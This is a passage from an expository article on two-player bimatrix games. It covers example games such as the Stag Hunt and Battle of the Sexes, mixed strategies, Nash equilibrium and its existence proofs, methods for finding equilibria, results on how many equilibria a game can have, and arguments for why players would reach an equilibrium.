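# Bimatrix games and payoff symmetry: equilibrium, coordination and the modelling of interacting agents

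## What a bimatrix game describes

A bimatrix game is a model of two players who each choose one action from a finite list without knowing the other's choice. The two choices together determine each player's payoff. The name comes from the two matrices, or tables of numbers, that define the game. One gives the first player's payoff for every pair of actions, and the other gives the second player's. Much of the theory concerns Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many of the standard examples are symmetric, which means roughly that both players face the same problem. Symmetry often makes a game easier to analyse but does not always make it easier to play. For example, two people who want to meet, and who like both possible meeting places equally, have identical interests but may still go to different places.

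The theory began with games in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. According to Kuhn's *Lectures on the Theory of Games* (2003), the mathematician John von Neumann was asking by 1926 how a player should act to get the most favourable result. He published an answer for two players, the minimax theorem, in 1928. By this theorem, every finite two-player game of this "zero-sum" kind has a value, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. One matrix is enough to describe such a game, since the second player's payoffs are the negatives of the first player's. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern applied the theory to economics in a 1944 book, where they also studied the coalitions that might form in games with more than two players.

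In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium point for any finite number of players with any payoffs and proved that every finite game has one. Nash (1951) gave a longer treatment in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assuming that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Bimatrix games are the two-player case of that theory. They need a second matrix because the players' interests may conflict, coincide or be a mix of the two.

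### The formal definition and the example games

A bimatrix game (A, B) consists of two m × n matrices. The row player picks a row i and receives the entry a_ij of A, where j is the column picked by the column player, who receives the entry b_ij of B (notation from von Stengel, 2021, *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*). Each row or column is a pure strategy.

Seven games, each with two actions per player, serve as examples throughout. A semicolon separates the first row of each matrix from the second.

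| Game | First action, second action | A (row player) | B (column player) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate, defect | [3 0; 5 1] | [3 5; 0 1] |
| Stag Hunt | stag, hare | [4 0; 3 3] | [4 3; 0 3] |
| Chicken | swerve, go straight | [0 −1; 1 −10] | [0 1; −1 −10] |
| Pure coordination | first place, second place | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| Hi-Lo | high, low | [2 0; 0 1] | [2 0; 0 1] |
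| Matching Pennies | heads, tails | [1 −1; −1 1] | [−1 1; 1 −1] |
| Battle of the Sexes | first event, second event | [2 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 2] |

In the first five games, B is the transpose of A (A with its rows written as columns), so b_ij = a_ji. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates against a defector gets 0, whether that player is the row player or the column player. The row player's matrix is therefore enough to describe each of these games.

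In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get 1 if they both defect and 3 if they both cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes two players, while hunting a hare yields 3 whatever the other player does. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses a little face, and if neither swerves they crash. Pure coordination and Hi-Lo both reward matching, but only in Hi-Lo is one way of matching better than the other. In Matching Pennies, the row player wins if the two coins show the same side and the column player wins if they differ, so it is the only zero-sum game in the table. In Battle of the Sexes, both players would rather go out together than apart, but the row player prefers the first event and the column player the second.

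A name like Stag Hunt refers to a pattern of payoffs, so the exact numbers can vary somewhat. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023), for example, uses a Stag Hunt in which a player who hunts hares gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if the other player also hunts hares.

### Mixed strategies and expected payoffs

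Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy for the row player is a list of probabilities x = (x_1, …, x_m), none negative and all summing to 1; a mixed strategy y for the column player does the same for the n columns. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Because the players randomise independently, row i and column j come up together with probability x_i y_j. Weighting each payoff by that probability and adding up gives the expected payoffs

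xᵀAy for the row player and xᵀBy for the column player,

where the superscript T turns the column of numbers x into a row, so that the matrix product makes sense.

In the Stag Hunt, if the column player chooses stag or hare with probability 1/2 each, the entries of Ay are the row player's expected payoffs from each action, 2 for stag (half of 4) and 3 for hare. If the row player chooses stag with probability 1/4, then xᵀAy = 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 3 = 2.75. The column player's expected payoff is lower, xᵀBy = 2, because the row player usually chooses hare. For fixed y, the row player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the entries of Ay, so it is linear in x. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Much of what makes two-player games tractable depends on this, since with three or more players the expected payoff to a single action involves products of the other players' probabilities.

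*Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) gives several interpretations of a mixed strategy, and more than one can hold at once. The player may use a randomising device. For example, submarines make occasional hard turns to detect anyone following them, and one American captain reportedly rolled dice to keep the turns unpredictable. The probabilities may also be frequencies, either in a large population of people who each play a fixed action or in one player's behaviour over time. Or they may describe the opponent's uncertainty. The row player may have firmly decided on stag, in which case x is the column player's belief about that decision.

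### Why "simultaneous" does not refer to the clock

In a bimatrix game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Descriptions of these games usually have the players move at the same time, but they don't have to. If one player writes down an action on Monday and the other writes one down on Friday without having seen the first, the game is the same as if both had written at the same time.

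If the second player does see the first move, the two-by-two matrix is the wrong description, but there is still a bimatrix game that fits. The trick is to list complete plans in place of single actions. Suppose that in Battle of the Sexes the row player buys a ticket first and the column player sees which. The row player still has two strategies. The column player now has four, because a plan must name a reply to each ticket:

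| | Always first | Same as row | Opposite of row | Always second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First event** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Second event** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. The column player again chooses before learning anything, this time picking a plan that specifies their later moves. The same construction works for any finite sequential game, including chess, but the matrices quickly become very large. If the first player has ten actions and the second has ten possible replies to each, the second player has ten billion plans.

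The matrix does not show the order of moves. Under the plan "always second", if the row player chooses the first event, the column player goes to the second event alone and gets 0 instead of 1. The column player would regret carrying this out, which is clear from the sequence of moves. In the matrix, however, the plan is one of four columns, and it does as well as any other against a row player who chooses the second event. Theorists who care about such threats therefore return to the game tree, or extensive form.

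### What the payoffs measure

Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences, including those between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the conditions under which such numbers exist. In the version in Leyton-Brown and Wright's *Modeling Strategic Situations*, a player's preferences must satisfy six axioms, including that the player can rank any two outcomes and that the ranking is transitive. If they do, there is a utility function for which the player always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The size of the numbers comes from the continuity axiom, which says that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. In the Stag Hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and an empty bag 0, so the hunter is indifferent between a certain hare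 and a three-in-four chance of a shared stag and otherwise nothing.

Maximising payoffs is thus hardly an extra assumption about selfishness. If a player cares about the other's welfare, the payoffs should already include that concern, and Nachbar points out that finding altruistic or spiteful subjects in a laboratory does not refute the theory. A modeller does make a substantive assumption when using amounts of money as payoffs. Nachbar gives the example of a player choosing among three rows with monetary payoffs [10 0; 0 10; 4 4]. Against an opponent who chooses each column half the time, the first two rows each earn 5 on average and the third always earns 4. For a risk-averse player whose utility is the square root of the money, the first two rows are worth about 1.6 and the third is worth 2, so this player chooses the third. In some biological models, strategies are variants of a gene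 and payoffs are expected numbers of offspring, so the payoffs do not represent preferences.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The theorem does not relate one player's unit to the other's either, and Nash thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable. So when two players "share" a payoff in Hi-Lo, the equality A = B means that they have the same preferences over outcomes and gambles. It does not show whether they enjoy success equally.

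### Changing payoffs without changing the choice

For the analysis of strategy, even more freedom is available. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other. Multiply A by a positive number α and add a constant c_j to every entry of column j, with a different constant for each column if desired. The row player's expected payoff becomes

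α xᵀAy + (c_1 y_1 + … + c_n y_n).

The part in brackets depends only on what the column player does, so it does not change how the row player ranks their own strategies. The corresponding changes for the column player are multiplying B by a positive number and adding a constant to each of its rows. In Nachbar's example, [5 11; 2 14], subtracting 2 from the first column and 11 from the second, then dividing by 3, gives [1 0; 0 1], the matrix of pure coordination.

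Two games can therefore pose the same strategic problem while differing greatly in who ends up well off. Subtracting 3 from the first column of the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix turns [3 0; 5 1] into [0 0; 2 1], and the first row of B changes in the same way. Defecting is still better whatever the other player does, but two defectors now get 1 each and two cooperators get 0, so there is no longer a dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the same subtraction turns [4 0; 3 3] into [1 0; 0 3], which is a Hi-Lo game where matching on hare is better than matching on stag. The two games have the same best responses, although the hunters in the original would both prefer the stag.

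The technique can also show that a game has been mislabelled. In a popular version of the police-station story, a suspect hears that the partner has already confessed and that things will go easier for a suspect who confesses as well. Nachbar observes that this story often describes a game like [0 −4; −2 −3], with silence first and confession second, where silence is the better reply to silence. Adding 2 to the first column and 4 to the second gives [2 0; 0 1], so the game is equivalent to Hi-Lo and the suspects' problem is whether they can trust each other to stay silent.

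*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, among changes that alter each entry of a matrix by a rule of its own, only these are safe in every game. Other changes can be safe in particular games. For instance, raising the 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 6 leaves defection the best response to everything. A game with two actions per player has eight payoffs, but Marris and colleagues show that two angles are enough to describe any nontrivial one up to safe changes. When they keep only the pattern of best responses and ignore the order of actions and players, 15 classes remain.

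### What the two matrices leave out

The payoff matrices A and B record only the players' strategies and payoffs, and some of what they leave out may matter to the people involved.

The standard analysis of a bimatrix game leaves out uncertainty about payoffs, since it assumes that both players know both matrices. In practice, each player may know the prizes at stake but not how the other feels about them or how much risk the other will bear. Experimenters have the same difficulty because they can fix the prizes in a laboratory game but not the subjects' utilities. The usual extension is a Bayesian game, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines as a game in which players hold beliefs about the state of the world and update them when they receive private information.

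A bimatrix game also models a single meeting, with no past or future interaction between the players. A pair who went to the first event last week would face the same payoff matrices A and B as two strangers. To account for repetition, a modeller must build a larger game whose strategies are plans for the whole series of meetings.

A bimatrix game also leaves out communication, which can raise both players' expected payoffs. If the couple in Battle of the Sexes toss one coin together and go to the first event on heads and the second on tails, they always meet, and each expects 1.5. If they toss separate coins, they meet only half the time, and each expects 0.75. No pair of independent mixed strategies x and y can reproduce the shared coin, because independence puts some probability on the mismatched cells whenever both players randomise. A shared signal or a round of talk before the choice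 has to be added to the model explicitly, which makes it a different game.

Finally, the names of the actions, such as "stag" or "first event", help the reader but are not part of the mathematics. The game has only numbered rows and columns, and even their order is arbitrary. In pure coordination, reversing the order of the column player's options changes [1 0; 0 1] to [0 1; 1 0]. The players now succeed by choosing different numbers, but the game is the same. The table therefore omits information that real players could use. For example, two people trying to meet in a city would find it useful to know that one of the places is the central station.

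## Nash equilibrium: definition, existence and how to find it

A Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game (A, B) is a pair of strategies (x, y), each of which is a best response to the other. In symbols,

xᵀAy ≥ x̂ᵀAy and xᵀBy ≥ xᵀBŷ

for every mixed strategy x̂ of the row player and every mixed strategy ŷ of the column player. Each inequality changes one player's strategy and holds the other's fixed, so the players may still be able to gain by changing together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would do better by cooperating.

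A player's regret is the most they could gain by changing their strategy while the other player's stays the same. If the row player in the Stag Hunt hunts a stag while the column player hunts a hare, the row player's regret is 3, because switching to hare would raise the payoff from 0 to 3. The column player's regret is 1. At an equilibrium both regrets are zero.

Equilibria in pure strategies are easy to find. A cell is an equilibrium exactly when its entry in A is the largest in its column and its entry in B is the largest in its row, counting ties. The Stag Hunt has two such cells, one where both players choose stag and one where both choose hare. Matching Pennies has none, so any equilibrium of that game must involve randomising.

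### The best-response condition

To check a mixed strategy directly against the definition, one would have to compare it with infinitely many alternatives. Nash showed that it is enough to look at single actions: a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action in its support is a best response. Von Stengel gives a short proof. Let u be the largest entry of Ay, which is the most that any single row earns against y. Since the probabilities x_i add up to 1,

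xᵀAy = Σ x_i (Ay)_i = u − Σ x_i (u − (Ay)_i).

No term in the last sum is negative, so the expected payoff cannot exceed u. It equals u only if every term is zero, which means each row either has probability zero or earns u. The same argument works for the column player.

A player never does better by randomising than by playing the best single action. At a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between all the actions in their support, so their own payoffs give them no reason to choose one set of probabilities for those actions over another. The probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent, so they depend on the other player's payoffs.

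In Battle of the Sexes, if the row player goes to the first event with probability p, the column player expects p from the first event and 2(1 − p) from the second. These are equal when p = 2/3. The row player's payoffs determine the column player's probability q of going to the first event, through 2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3. Now suppose the row player comes to like the first event much more, and the row player's payoff for meeting there rises from 2 to 10. In the mixed equilibrium, the row player still goes there with probability 2/3, but the column player goes there with probability only 1/11.

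The same calculation gives the equilibria of all seven example games:

| Game | Pure equilibria, with payoffs | Mixed equilibrium: probability of first action | Payoff to each player in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect (1, 1) | none | |
| Stag Hunt | both stag (4, 4); both hare (3, 3) | 3/4 for each player | 3 |
| Chicken | only the row player swerves (−1, 1); only the column player swerves (1, −1) | 9/10 for each player | −1/10 |
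| Pure coordination | both first (1, 1); both second (1, 1) | 1/2 for each player | 1/2 |
| Hi-Lo | both high (2, 2); both low (1, 1) | 1/3 for each player | 2/3 |
| Matching Pennies | none | 1/2 for each player | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | both first (2, 1); both second (1, 2) | 2/3 for row, 1/3 for column | 2/3 |

In the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo, both players choose high less often than low. Matching on high is worth twice as much as matching on low, so each player is indifferent between the two choices only if the other chooses high half as often as low.

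### Finding the equilibria of a 3 × 2 game

With the best-response condition, finding equilibria becomes a finite search. For each pair of possible supports, one works out which probabilities would make the supported actions equally good, then checks whether the result is an equilibrium. Von Stengel illustrates this with the game

A = [3 3; 2 5; 0 6], B = [3 2; 2 4; 3 0].

Let q be the probability that the column player chooses the right-hand column. The row player's expected payoff is then 3 from row 1, 2 + 3q from row 2 and 6q from row 3. Row 1 is best when q is below 1/3, row 2 when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and row 3 when q is above 2/3. Rows 1 and 2 tie at q = 1/3, and rows 2 and 3 tie at q = 2/3.

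If the column player always chooses left, the row player's only best response is row 1. Left is also the best response to row 1, since it gives the column player 3 and right gives 2. So (row 1, left) is an equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 to each player. There is no equilibrium in which the column player always chooses right, because the row player's only best response would be row 3, and against row 3 the column player does better with left.

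In any other equilibrium the column player uses both columns and must be indifferent between them. The two columns pay the same when 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 = 2x_1 + 4x_2, or more simply x_1 + 3x_3 = 2x_2. No single row satisfies this equation, so the row player must be mixing as well. That leaves four possible supports:

- **Rows 1 and 2.** These tie at q = 1/3, where both pay 3 and row 3 pays only 2. With x_3 = 0, the column player's indifference requires x_1 = 2x_2, so x = (2/3, 1/3, 0). This is an equilibrium, and it pays 3 to the row player and 8/3 to the column player.
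- **Rows 2 and 3.** These tie at q = 2/3, where both pay 4 and row 1 pays 3. Indifference requires 3x_3 = 2x_2, so x = (0, 3/5, 2/5). This is an equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 12/5.
- **Rows 1 and 3.** These tie at q = 1/2, where both pay 3. But row 2 then pays 3.5, so a row player who mixed rows 1 and 3 would have a regret of 0.5. The column player's side fails too. Left is better than right against row 1 and also against row 3, so no mixture of the two rows can make the column player indifferent. Solving the equation anyway gives x_1 = 3/2 and x_3 = −1/2, which are not probabilities.
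- **All three rows.** Rows 1 and 2 tie only at q = 1/3, and rows 2 and 3 only at q = 2/3, so the three never tie together.

The game thus has three equilibria. The row player does best in the one that uses rows 2 and 3, and the column player does best in the pure one.

The case of rows 1 and 3 shows why the last check is necessary, since actions in a support can have equal payoffs while an action outside it has a higher one. The general method, support enumeration, solves the linear equations for equal payoffs for each pair of supports, then discards any solution that has a negative probability or leaves a better action unused. In most games only supports of equal size matter, for a reason given below, but the number of such pairs still grows quickly, from 184,755 with ten actions per player to about 138 billion with twenty. Faster methods exist, but no known algorithm is fast on every bimatrix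 game.

### Nash's existence proof

Support enumeration finds whatever equilibria there are, but it does not prove that any exist. Nash's 1950 existence proof applied Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule that sends each pair of strategies to the set of best responses to it. His 1951 paper gave another proof, which he thought a considerable improvement. It needs only Brouwer's theorem, an older result about ordinary functions.

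The proof starts from any pair of strategies (x, y) and adjusts both. For each row i, define the gain

g_i = max(0, (Ay)_i − xᵀAy).

This is how much more row i would earn than the row player's current average, or zero if it would earn no more. The adjusted strategy gives row i the probability

x_i′ = (x_i + g_i) / (1 + g_1 + … + g_m).

The numerator adds weight to every row that does better than average. The denominator scales the numbers down so they again sum to 1. The column player's y′ is calculated the same way. For example, suppose both players in Matching Pennies show heads. The row player has won and has nothing to gain by switching. The column player would gain 2 by showing tails, so the column player's adjusted probabilities are 1/3 for heads and (0 + 2)/3 = 2/3 for tails.

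Small changes in (x, y) produce only small changes in (x′, y′), so this map is continuous. The set of strategy pairs is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from such a set to itself has a fixed point, which is a point that the map sends to itself. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve that stays inside a square and runs from its left side to its right side must meet the diagonal.

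The fixed points are exactly the equilibria. If (x, y) is an equilibrium, no action does better than the current average, so all the gains are zero and the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose (x, y) is a fixed point. The row player's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the rows in the support, and these cannot all be above their average. So some row i with x_i > 0 has g_i = 0, and the map changes its probability to x_i / (1 + g_1 + … + g_m). Because (x, y) is a fixed point, this equals x_i, so the denominator is 1 and every row's gain is zero. No row does better than x, and by the same argument no column does better than y, so (x, y) is an equilibrium.

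The proof depends on mixed strategies because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the pure strategy pairs, which are isolated points. Matching Pennies, for example, has no pure equilibrium. The proof also works for any finite number of players, and Nash used the same map to show that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries. But the proof does not locate a fixed point or establish whether applying the map repeatedly would lead to one.

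### Nondegenerate games and the odd number of equilibria

All seven example games and the 3 × 2 game have either one equilibrium or three. Nondegeneracy explains this pattern. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than it has actions in its support. For instance, each pure strategy must have a single best response. Games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution are nondegenerate with probability 1, because degeneracy requires an exact tie.

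In a nondegenerate game, the strategies x and y in any equilibrium (x, y) have supports of the same size. Every action in the support of x is a best response to y, by the best-response condition. Nondegeneracy means that y has no more pure best responses than actions in its support. So x uses no more actions than y, and by the same reasoning y uses no more than x.

The number of equilibria is also odd. Von Stengel derives this from Lemke and Howson's 1964 algorithm. By the best-response condition, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each action of both players is either unplayed or a best response. The algorithm drops this requirement for one action and follows the pairs that satisfy it for all the others. It starts at an artificial point where every action is unplayed.

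Suppose that in the 3 × 2 game the requirement is waived for row 2.

1. The row player starts with row 2, and the column player's best response is right.
2. The best response to right is row 3, so the row player moves weight from row 2 to row 3. This continues until the column player is indifferent, at x = (0, 3/5, 2/5).
3. The column player then moves weight from right to left until row 2 is as good as row 3, at q = 2/3.

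Row 2 is now a best response, so the path has reached the equilibrium in which the row player mixes rows 2 and 3. Starting from the pure equilibrium (row 1, left) and waiving the same requirement leads to the equilibrium in which the row player mixes rows 1 and 2.

In a nondegenerate game these paths never branch, so each has two ends, and every end is either an equilibrium or the artificial starting point. The total number of ends is even, so removing the artificial one leaves an odd number of equilibria. Since an odd number cannot be zero, this also proves that equilibria exist, and unlike Nash's proof it gives a method for finding one. With a suitable rule for breaking ties, the method works for degenerate games too.

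Degenerate games need not have an odd number of equilibria. In one of Nash's examples, both players have the matrix [1 0; 0 0]. The only two equilibria are both players choosing the first action and both choosing the second, where neither can gain by switching alone. A degenerate game can also have infinitely many equilibria. This is common in games built from a sequence of moves, such as the version of Battle of the Sexes in which the row player buys a ticket first. If that ticket is for the first event, the plans "always first" and "same as row" give the column player the same payoff, and any mixture of the two forms an equilibrium with the row player's choice.

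### How many equilibria a game can have

Pure coordination with n actions per player has 2^n − 1 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of actions. That makes seven for three actions and 1,023 for ten. In each equilibrium, both players choose uniformly from the same set of k actions. Every action in the set then succeeds with probability 1/k and any other action always fails, so neither player can gain by switching. Quint and Shubik (1994) showed in *On the Number of Nash Equilibria in a Bimatrix Game* that for every odd number up to 2^n − 1, some n × n game has exactly that many equilibria. They conjectured that no nondegenerate n × n game has more than 2^n − 1.

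The conjecture holds for up to four actions per player. Von Stengel showed that it is false in general in *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games* (1999), with a construction that gives roughly 2.414^n/√n equilibria in n × n games. The known upper bound is about 2.598^n/√n. The first counterexample was a 6 × 6 game with 75 equilibria, compared with the conjectured maximum of 63.

The results come from representing each player's strategies, together with the other player's best responses to them, as a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. In a nondegenerate game, every equilibrium strategy is a separate corner of a polytope, so such a game cannot have more equilibria than a polytope has corners. For 5 × 5 games this bound is too weak to settle the conjecture, since the polytopes can have 42 corners.

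Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2025), in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, found a stronger bound. Every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and half have each sign if the artificial equilibrium is included. They showed that two equilibrium corners joined by an edge have opposite signs. A triangular face can therefore contain at most two equilibrium corners, because edges join all three of its corners and two of the three would share a sign. They checked the resulting bound by computer on the 159,375 types of polytope with the most corners and dealt with the rest by further arguments. They concluded that a nondegenerate 5 × 5 game has at most 31 equilibria, as Quint and Shubik had conjectured. The conjecture is therefore true up to n = 5, but it is false from n = 6.

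Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) also studied games in which the players have different numbers of actions, in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*. Earlier results showed that a game with two rows and n columns has at most n + 1 equilibria if n is even and n if n is odd, so the 3 × 2 game above has the maximum number for its size. The three mathematicians showed that with three rows and n columns the maximum is 2n + 1 when n is 3 or at least 5, and seven when n is 4. For 4 × 5 games the maximum is 17, below the upper bound of 26 obtained by counting corners.

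It is unclear how often such large numbers of equilibria matter in practice. Games built like von Stengel's counterexamples need very precise payoffs, and Ickstadt and colleagues think they are unlikely to arise outside mathematics. But they also cite a result by McLennan and Berg that the average number of equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the game for some ways of drawing payoffs at random.

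*Games with the Total Bandwagon Property* (Honda, 2015) reports that Quint and Shubik proved the original conjecture in 2002 for games with shared payoffs (A = B). Honda also shows that a symmetric n × n game has 2^n − 1 symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy, if and only if every best response to a mixed strategy is an action that the strategy already uses. Pure coordination and Hi-Lo both have this property, because an action that the other player is certain to avoid is never a best response.

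### Interchangeable strategies and the zero-sum case

Having several equilibria is harmless in a zero-sum game. There B = −A, so the column player wants xᵀAy to be as small as possible. Suppose that (x, y) and (x̂, ŷ) are both equilibria. Then

xᵀAy ≥ x̂ᵀAy ≥ x̂ᵀAŷ ≥ xᵀAŷ ≥ xᵀAy.

The first and third inequalities hold because the row player cannot gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the second and fourth hold because the column player cannot reduce the row player's payoff by leaving one. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. Therefore x is a best response to ŷ and ŷ is a best response to x, so (x, ŷ) is also an equilibrium. The same argument shows that (x̂, y) is an equilibrium.

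The common payoff is the game's value in von Neumann's minimax theorem. Each player can work out alone how to secure it. The row player chooses the x that maximises the lowest payoff against any column, and the column player chooses the y that minimises the row player's highest payoff from any row. As von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, these are two linear programs, problems of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. They are duals of each other, so a standard theorem guarantees their optimal values are equal.

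For example, suppose the column player's payoffs in the 3 × 2 game are −A instead of B. The value of the game is then 3. In equilibrium, the row player must choose row 1, and the column player may choose right with any probability from 0 to 1/3. There are infinitely many equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs, and the column player can pick any of these strategies without knowing which one the row player expects. With the original matrix B, however, the row player's equilibrium payoff may be 3 or 4.

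Nash called a game solvable if its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in this way. Zero-sum games are always solvable, and so is any game with a single equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pure coordination is not solvable, because if the row player follows the equilibrium at the first place and the column player follows the one at the second, each is using an equilibrium strategy but both get 0.

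Failing to coordinate can also be worse than missing a meeting. In another of Nash's unsolvable games, A = [1 −1; −4 2] and B = [2 −4; −1 1]. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium with payoffs 1 and 2, and both choosing the second is an equilibrium with payoffs 2 and 1. If each player aims for the equilibrium they prefer, the row player chooses the second action and the column player the first, and they get −4 and −1. Nash noted that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the first equilibrium, although both satisfy the definition.

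## Why players would be expected to play an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would want to change strategy alone, but the definition does not explain how the players would arrive at an equilibrium. In a pure coordination game, two people who are both heading to the first meeting place have no reason to change their plans, but neither can see where the other is going. To predict that they will meet, a theorist needs a further claim about what each expects the other to do.

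Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, gives a reason for studying equilibria that does not depend on this claim. If a theorist can predict what every player will do, and the players are rational and understand their situation, then the prediction must be an equilibrium. Otherwise at least one player could gain by departing from it. This argument rules out predictions that are not equilibria, but it does not select among the three equilibria of the Stag Hunt or show that any prediction is possible. Stronger arguments need a premise about where the players' expectations come from.

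### Agreements and advice

Players may expect each other to play an equilibrium because they have agreed to. Suppose they can talk beforehand, but nobody can enforce what they agree. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, observes that an agreement on anything other than an equilibrium is then meaningless, because some player has an incentive to break it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to keep a promise to cooperate gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. But in pure coordination, a player who expects the other to keep an agreement to meet at the first place will want to keep it too.

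The argument assumes that the players reach an agreement and trust it. Bernheim notes that the negotiation is presumably a game as well, so the argument may be circular. A rational player could also break the agreement in the belief that the other player, expecting this, will break it too. Bernheim considers this possible but improbable. Talking can also give the players options that the original game lacked. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) point out in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that some kinds of communication let players correlate their choices. The couple in Battle of the Sexes could agree to follow a single coin toss, and each would want to follow it if the other did.

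Hillas and Kohlberg also describe an older story from von Neumann and Morgenstern in which game theorists advise the players. If all theorists give the same advice and everyone knows what it is, the advice must be an equilibrium, or some player will ignore it. But in pure coordination the theorists have the same difficulty as the players, since the payoffs give them no reason to recommend one place over the other.

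### Experience in large populations

In his doctoral thesis, Nash gave another explanation, which he called "mass action" and left out of his 1951 paper. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the passage. In this explanation, each position in the game has a large population, and each play matches randomly chosen members. The players need not know the payoff matrices or reason about one another. They only learn from experience how well each action does.

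Nash assumed that the frequency of each action in each population is stable. People who have learned the average payoffs will then use only the best actions, so every action in use is a best response to the frequencies in the other population. The frequencies therefore form an equilibrium, by the best-response condition. Even if the equilibrium is mixed, no individual has to randomise.

Whether frequencies settle depends on how people adjust. The economist Jörgen Weibull, one of the speakers recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, considered people who only copy actions already in use. Such a population can stay unchanged without being in equilibrium. If everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates, for example, there is no defector to copy, but if a few defectors arrive, they earn more and defection spreads. Weibull showed that for a broad class of imitation processes, every dynamically stable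 state is a Nash equilibrium. He also showed that if a process starts with every action in use and converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. But it may not converge. In Matching Pennies, when most row players show heads, column players do better with tails. Once enough column players switch, row players do better with tails too, and the populations can keep cycling.

Bernheim rejects repetition as a justification for equilibrium. He argues that players who know they will repeat a game are playing a larger game, and that if they do not know, nothing links one round to the next. Nash's large-population explanation partly avoids this objection, because a person who rarely meets the same opponent twice has little influence on later opponents but can still learn from earlier ones. The explanation therefore suits common encounters, such as drivers meeting on a road, better than a single meeting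 in an unfamiliar situation. It also implies that the outcome depends on history. In Hi-Lo, if fewer than a third of each population choose high, low has the higher average payoff, and experience leads both populations to the worse equilibrium.

### What follows from rationality

In the thesis, Nash also considered a single play by rational people who know the game. He supposed that there is a unique rational prediction, that the players can work it out, and that knowing it does not lead them to act differently. Such a prediction has to be an equilibrium. This reasoning works well for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. But when a game has several, supposing that the prediction is unique means assuming that the players have already settled on one of them.

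Bernheim and, independently, Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what can be concluded without that premise. Bernheim assumed that the players know the game and that their rationality is common knowledge, meaning both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. The actions consistent with these assumptions are called rationalizable. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, call an action justifiable if it is optimal given some belief about what the other player will do. To be rationalizable, an action must be justifiable by a belief that gives positive probability only to actions the other player could justify with beliefs that meet the same requirement, and so on without end.

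With two players, one can find the rationalizable actions by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, does better against everything the opponent might do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only defection. In other games it can leave much more than the equilibria. After one action per player has been deleted, an example of Bernheim's becomes

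A = [0 2 7; 5 3 5; 7 2 0], B = [7 5 0; 2 3 2; 0 5 7].

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose their second action, which pays 3 to each. But the row player can also justify row 1 by expecting column 3. The column player would choose column 3 if they expected row 3, the row player would choose row 3 if they expected column 1, and the column player would choose column 1 if they expected row 1. The reasoning is then back at row 1 and can continue forever without anyone choosing irrationally. All three rows and all three columns are rationalizable.

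Both actions in pure coordination are rationalizable too. Going to either place is optimal for a player who expects the other to go there. So the row player may go to the first place and the column player to the second, each expecting to meet the other. Both are rational, and each may be certain that the other is, but they get 0. Common knowledge of rationality therefore does not guarantee that the players reach any equilibrium.

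### What the players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what knowledge would be enough for equilibrium. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over the other player's actions. A player knows a fact if they give it probability 1, and two players mutually know it if each of them knows it. Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge because neither player has to know that the other knows the fact.

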